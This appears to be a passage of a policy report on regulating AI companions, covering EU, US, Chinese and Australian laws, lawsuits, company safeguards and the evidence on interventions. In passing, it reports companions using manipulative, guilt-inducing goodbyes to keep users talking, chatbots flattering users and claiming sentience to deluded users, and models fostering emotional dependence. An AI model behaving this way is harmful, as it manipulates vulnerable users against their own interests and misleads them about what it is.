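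Waiting to act does increasing harm. People may become dependent or deluded in the meantime, and companies build their businesses around whatever the law allows. Goutbeek argues that banning paid influence inside chatbot answers would be easy now, while the big providers say they oppose the practice, but very hard once investors are counting on the revenue. The experience with social media partly supports his argument. The European Commission (2026) did not reach a preliminary finding against TikTok for addictive design until February 2026, although the EU's law on online platforms clearly covers TikTok.

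Research is unlikely to catch up with AI companions by itself. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center held a workshop on companions with Anthropic in November 2025, and the resulting report (Linthicum, 2026, in *AI Companions*) appeared ten months later. In those ten months, Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to under-18s and ran out of money. Even a well-run year-long study may describe chatbots that its participants can no longer use.

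The dilemma is not equally sharp for every measure. If p is the chance that a rule really would prevent harm, then acting now makes sense when:

p × harm prevented during the wait > cost of the rule during the wait

At p = 25%, a rule is worth adopting early only if the harm it might prevent is more than four times the burden it imposes. A rule against companions making users feel guilty for saying goodbye would easily meet this test, because users would lose almost nothing and at least one app already works without such replies. A ban on companions for adults would need much better evidence. The formula doesn't account for how seldom governments promptly repeal a rule that turns out to be useless.

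Waiting is also more defensible if someone is collecting evidence in the meantime. Goutbeek proposes an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP can't ban cars, but when the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the maker withdrew it. Five-star cars later had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. AI companions would be harder to rate. A crash test takes seconds and gives the same result for every buyer, but some harmful companion behaviour, Goutbeek stresses, may appear only after months of personalised conversation.

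### The request from members of the European Parliament

According to Haeck, two weeks before the report came out, dozens of members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to look into restricting companion services under the EU's AI Act because of concerns about mental health. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm*, a 22 January article for the news service MLex, seems to describe the same initiative with a different emphasis. In that account, the lawmakers wanted the Commission to use existing digital laws to protect minors, cited companion chatbots as a risk, and asked whether the Commission would propose binding rules on age checks.

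In a separate request the same month, on 15 January, 57 EU lawmakers called for a ban on apps that generate nude images of people, after X's chatbot Grok had produced such images without their subjects' consent. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) explains the procedure, which could also be used for AI companions. The Commission is supposed to review the Act's list of banned uses every year, but it missed the first deadline, in August 2025.

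Parliament as a whole had gone further on age. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, it called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The January request concerned the services themselves, so it could in principle affect adults.

### One law for many risks, or rules for companions?

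Bengio told Haeck to expect new regulation, but he opposed rules specific to companions and preferred horizontal legislation, which deals with several risks at once. Haeck doesn't report his reasons, though Bengio's first point suggests one. If an ordinary chatbot can become a companion, a law about companion apps would miss ChatGPT, and a user who lost access to Replika could switch to it. Bengio and colleagues also note that major legislation usually takes years while AI capabilities improve from month to month, so a separate law for each product would always be late.

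The lawmakers' request to the Commission fits his view better than it first appears, because they asked for a restriction on companions within the AI Act, which is itself a general law. In practice, people disagree about whether general laws can cover companions without provisions written for them.

The EU has no law specific to companions, and Negreiro and Anaç say only that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the data protection rules "may" apply. Goutbeek explains why they are difficult to apply. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that slowly makes someone dependent by agreeing with everything may not fall under the ban, because the user knows about every message and the dependence can emerge from training without anyone intending it. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial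 Companionship* (2026), a study by a law clinic at Sciences Po for the European consumer organisation, reached a similar conclusion after testing Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI.

The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover harmful manipulation, but only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. People grew attached to Replika long before such models existed. The Digital Services Act puts its toughest duties on very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, enough to qualify, but those duties would then apply to searches and not to the conversations in which people become attached.

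Transparency rules don't solve the problem either. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief “Ethical challenges of AI companions”* argues that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough. Most members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI seem well aware that their partner is software, which supports this argument.

Hayes makes the same complaint in *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, a policy brief published at Mila, Bengio's own institute in Canada. The brief calls existing digital rules "ill-equipped" for the risks that chatbots pose to young people, including emotional dependence. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems That Perform Intimacy Need New Governance Frameworks* explains why Canadian law doesn't fit chatbots: its rules on online harm deal with content, its privacy laws with consent, and its liability rules with platforms that host what other people write, but a chatbot writes the material itself,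 for one person. Both arguments are about chatbots in general, so they support new rules without requiring a separate category for companions.

Those who want a separate category argue that companions are fundamentally different. *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a contribution that describes them as "explicitly designed to resist termination by nurturing dependency" and cites Bengio's call for international limits on high-risk AI capabilities in support. This use of Bengio's call stretches his position, given what he told Haeck. The description also overstates the evidence, since nobody has shown that companies plan the clingy goodbyes.

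A workable middle course is to write specific duties into a general law and base them on how people use a system. Qian and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want the UK's Online Safety Act to cover every type of AI companion. The Act currently leaves out many of them because they are not search engines, pornography sites or services on which users talk to each other. Goutbeek would use the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, and apply the duties wherever people demonstrably rely on a system for emotional support, whatever its maker calls it.

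Goutbeek's definition solves the problem of the accidental companion but creates others. He would forbid advertising on any chatbot that responds to therapeutic concerns or simulates empathy, which nearly every general-purpose chatbot does. A company that wanted to keep its ads would have to make its chatbot turn away people in distress. He would also prohibit systems that present themselves as in love with the user. Applied literally, that would ban romantic companions, even for adults who know what they are and chose them for that reason.

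## What have governments and companies done about it?

Most laws on AI companions require the companions to disclose that they are not human, respond to signs of suicide risk, and treat minors differently. China goes further with rules that, since July 2026, have forbidden providers to induce emotional dependence in users of any age. New York will ban a dozen companion-like features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. Companies have added age checks and parental controls and have retrained their models, but there is little evidence yet that any of these measures reduces dependence.

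| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Does it address dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Companions with memory that ask about feelings | Crisis referrals, "not human" notices | Attorney general | No |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Crisis referrals, break reminders for known minors | Injured users, by suing | Barely |
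| California SB 1119, 2026 | Companion chatbots, for child safety | Time limits, alerts to parents, audits | Companies face legal liability | Partly, for minors |
| New York, 2026 | Nearly all chatbots, for users under 18 | Ban on 12 features, age checks | Attorney general | Yes, for minors |
| China, 2026 | Services with continuing emotional interaction | Ban on inducing dependence, two-hour reminders | Internet regulator and other agencies | Yes, for everyone |
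| EU AI Act | AI systems that interact with people | Disclosure, ban on harmful manipulation | Mainly national authorities | Only in narrow cases |

### The first American laws

New York passed the first American rules on AI companions in May 2025, as part of its budget. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day of violation.

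The law defines a companion narrowly, as a system that does all three of the following: remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if it kept the persona and the memory. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt.

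California's definition is wider. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites analysts who fear that these exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots from the law. The word "only" makes the first exemption hard to apply to ChatGPT, which people use for many other purposes too.

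SB 243 requires every operator to have and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. Operators must tell adults that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the companion is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

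SB 243 requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors, so a child who gives a false age, as many do on social media, won't get them.

### The state laws of 2026

State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, and 16 became law, according to JCOTS. Seven states used SB 243 as a model. Most of the bills combine regular notices that the chatbot is not human, crisis referrals, annual reports, stricter rules for minors and enforcement by the attorney general.

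State legislators have focused on minors partly for tactical reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and several states wrote their bills to fit that exception. Legislators therefore had a reason to leave adults out that was unrelated to the evidence on who becomes dependent.

Some of the new laws regulate the features that keep people talking. Oregon's and Washington's laws, both effective on 1 January 2027, restrict reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Such messages are much like the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps.

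Virginia considered a more direct approach in SB 796, which would have required large chatbot operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. It would also have required a "not human" notice every 30 minutes. The legislature sent the bill for study instead of passing it. As OpenAI's estimates illustrate, even an accurate system for detecting dependence would wrongly flag many people if the condition is rare. Suggesting that they call a friend would do little harm, but locking them out of the service might hurt them.

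JCOTS recommends that Virginia try again, this time by regulating design features. It concludes that separating companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". Bengio objects to a law for companions alone on similar grounds.

California has since passed a second law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed too late to be included in the Virginia count. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law imposes time limits on minors' use and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Operators must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to *SB 1119*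 (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. Outside researchers will therefore learn little from the audits. OpenAI supported the bill.

### New York's banned features

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest in regulating how a chatbot behaves. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to under-18s. Several correspond to the usual explanations of attachment:

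- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- encouraging the user to keep secrets or withdraw from other people

The law applies to nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, including ChatGPT. An assistant for research or customer service is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. A teenager who starts by asking a chatbot for homework help and ends up confiding in it therefore has the same protection as one who downloads a companion app like Replika.

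The law also affects adults, who will have to pass an age check to keep an AI partner. An operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, and it cannot just accept a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

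ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's law bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions even when the user asks for them, so a chatbot could break the law by telling a teenager which of two novels it prefers.

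The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a 15-year-old mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating and asks on Tuesday for a low-calorie meal plan, the rule bars the chatbot from using the earlier message to recognize that the request is alarming. The evidence for the rule is also weak, since access to earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot in the month-long British trial.

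### China's rule against inducing dependence

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by a law firm, shows how many of the articles deal with dependence:

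- Article 8 forbids providers to cater excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- Article 10 forbids them to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time whenever continuous use passes another two hours, and a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated if a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
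- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation.

Translations of Article 8 differ on whether a regulator would have to prove that a service both induced dependency and damaged relationships, or only one of these. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) uses "and", while the state newspaper Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". If both are required, the ban would not cover a service whose user is dependent but still sees friends. Latham & Watkins also describes the two-hour reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to everyone.

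Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the assessment before listing the app. A threshold based on users makes more sense for companions than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is based on the computing power used to train a model.

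The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone has been harmed. Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a much bigger threat to a company with millions of users.

The largest companies responded by removing features. Doubao, with roughly 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with around 166 million, gave users ten days' notice before shutting down the personas they had built. Tencent had already removed such personas in June. Just Security describes users who mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, others who were angry at losing a companion they saw as a lover, and some parents who were relieved.

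People in China can still use AI companions after the shutdown. ByteDance directed users of its Doubao assistant to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. Children can still register with an adult's identity or phone number. The general assistants also remain available, and as Bengio told Politico, an ordinary chatbot can become a companion. The safety assessment covers how long people use the service but has no separate category for emotional dependence, so a provider could file a complete assessment without estimating how many of its users are dependent.

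### Europe and Australia

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require repeated reminders. The Act's ban on manipulation is hard to apply to dependence that develops gradually, which helps explain why members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in January to consider restricting AI companions.

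In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require age checks on companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces them. The UK's Online Safety Act still does not cover many companion chatbots, as Qian and colleagues pointed out. None of these rules would limit a friendly companion that gives accurate answers and never mentions sex or self-harm, even if a user spends every evening with it.

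### Two users, four hours a day

Suppose a 16-year-old and an adult each spend four hours a day, without a break, with an AI companion that plays a romantic partner. The company knows their ages, and neither user has mentioned self-harm. The table compares California's SB 243 with China's rules for these two users.

| | 16-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Must be told that the companion is AI. Gets a break reminder after three hours. May keep the companion and carry on. | Gets no reminder, unless a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human. |
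| China | May not have a virtual partner. Other companion services must run in a minor mode with reality reminders and options to limit time. | Must be told that the companion is AI. Gets a reminder after two hours and another if the session passes four. Gets an extra notice if the provider detects signs of dependence. |

Neither California's law nor China's would stop an adult from spending four hours a day with an AI companion. In California, this could continue without any intervention. In China, the provider would have to show a few notices, but the adult could close them and continue. The provider would also be breaking Chinese law if it had designed the service to make the adult dependent, but four hours of daily use alone wouldn't prove that.

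If the teenager's four hours consist of two sessions with a break for dinner, the three-hour reminder in SB 243 may never appear. If the teenager has claimed to be 18, the company treats them as an adult. California's time limits under Adam's Law should change the first outcome, because a limit is harder than a reminder to avoid by taking a break.

### Regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. Such orders let the commission obtain internal data that researchers lack, so a published report could still be valuable.

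State attorneys general have acted faster. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used addictive design to hook minors. This is one of the few public cases about dependence itself. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI in June for promoting ChatGPT in a way that suggested clinical expertise. In October, eight more states accused OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News. These cases are separate from the families' lawsuits over deaths. They rely mostly on general consumer protection law, so states can act without a law on AI companions.

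Congress has moved slowly. The KIDS Act, which passed the House, would require chatbots to remind minors to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but would also block state laws on the same matters. If the study found in 2031 that some of those laws had been working, blocking them would have been a mistake.

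### What companies have changed

OpenAI has published the most specific results. Its October 2025 account of sensitive conversations, the source of the 0.15% figure, also describes a GPT-5 update meant to discourage emotional reliance. In OpenAI's example, a user would rather talk to AI than to people, and the model answers that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them.

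OpenAI estimated that its update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 80% in real conversations that suggested emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of this kind, an automated grader found 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers.

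The clinicians' figure is the most believable of the three because people did the judging, and it is also the smallest. All three came from OpenAI, but they are consistent with the DelusionEval test, in which GPT-5.4, a later model, expressed a personal bond with the user far less often than GPT-4o. The training has probably changed how ChatGPT responds, but it is unknown whether fewer people are dependent on it.

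Companies' guidelines for their models' behaviour now also cover reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

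Anthropic's test is close to the one Kirk and Gabriel's team proposed. Its aim is sensible, but it is hard to apply, since a model can't easily predict what a user would think on reflection, and someone who craves the conversation is likely to say they endorse it.

Most other measures concern minors. JCOTS lists the main ones:

- OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and gives likely minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. Parents can link their accounts to their children's.
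- Google prevents its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion with minors.
- Meta has announced settings that let parents block individual AI characters or all of them.
- Snap lets parents turn off My AI.
- Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in 2025 and runs their accounts on a separate, more conservative model.

Character.AI's restriction is the most drastic because it removes the main product for minors. It also shows that a company can take such a step without waiting for a law. But it protects only the minors whom the company identifies, and a teenager who loses a companion there can switch to ChatGPT or a smaller app.

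Systems that estimate age from behaviour mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that a system identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would miss ten minors and restrict 45 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it restricted. A mistaken restriction is a nuisance for an adult who uses ChatGPT for work, but an adult who has had a romantic AI companion for a year could lose it overnight.

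Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, rates all of these companies' chatbots as high or unacceptable risks. The ratings don't measure whether the safeguards have reduced harm. JCOTS complains that companies publish too little about how their safeguards work and how effective they are.

### What has been tested

Lawmakers have mostly chosen measures that no one has tested on companion users. JCOTS acknowledges this, describing a choice between the risks of inaction and those of acting with "untested policy solutions". A few experiments done for other reasons give some idea of what effects to expect.

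The case for using "not human" reminders to reduce dependence is weak, because most people with an AI partner already know it isn't human. Reminders could also hurt, for example by making someone who turned to a companion out of loneliness feel more alone. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly varying how often reminders appear and how they are worded.

Reminders may be more useful for people who have begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious. But a notice every three hours is a weak response to the many messages to deluded users in which chatbots claimed to be sentient. It would be better to stop the model from making the claim, as New York's new law does for minors.

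No trial has yet shown that time limits work for heavy companion users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chatted longer each day were only slightly more emotionally dependent, so cutting their time would have helped little even if the extra use caused the whole difference. But participants averaged five minutes a day, and the effect could be much larger for someone who chats for four hours.

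What teenagers do instead matters at least as much. A limit might help if they go back to spending time with friends, much as texting a fellow student helped the Canadian students, but it would achieve nothing if they just switched to another app.

The evidence on making chatbots less human-like is better. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with cold chatbots became less attached than people with friendly ones, but their wellbeing was no better after a month. New York's ban on simulated emotions will therefore probably weaken attachment somewhat, but it is unlikely to make teenagers noticeably happier, at least in the short term. The trial included only adults, and adolescents may react more strongly.

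The evidence is strongest for rules that let people leave conversations freely. De Freitas and colleagues showed that when AI companions respond manipulatively to a goodbye, people stay in conversations that most of them still want to leave. Article 19 of China's rules bans this kind of obstruction for all users. American states that protect only minors could extend the rule to adults with almost no downside.

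Of the interventions so far, abruptly taking a companion away shows the clearest signs of harm. Replika's users grieved in 2023, as ChatGPT's did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the same happened on a larger scale with China's shutdown. Ten days is very little time for someone who has talked to the same persona every day for two years. In the experiment with imagined updates, people expected to mourn less when they could go back to the old version, so offering that option might soften the loss. Companies could also let users export their conversations or phase a persona out over several months. China's rules already give users the right to copy their chat records, but they require only advance notice when a service closes and set no minimum notice period.

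The new laws will produce some data, but little of it about dependence. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis-service referral notices they issued, but not how many people got help. Because the state laws start at different times, researchers could learn more by surveying teenagers in New York, Oregon and Washington before and after 1 January 2027 and comparing the changes with those in states without such a law. They would have to run the first survey within the next few weeks.
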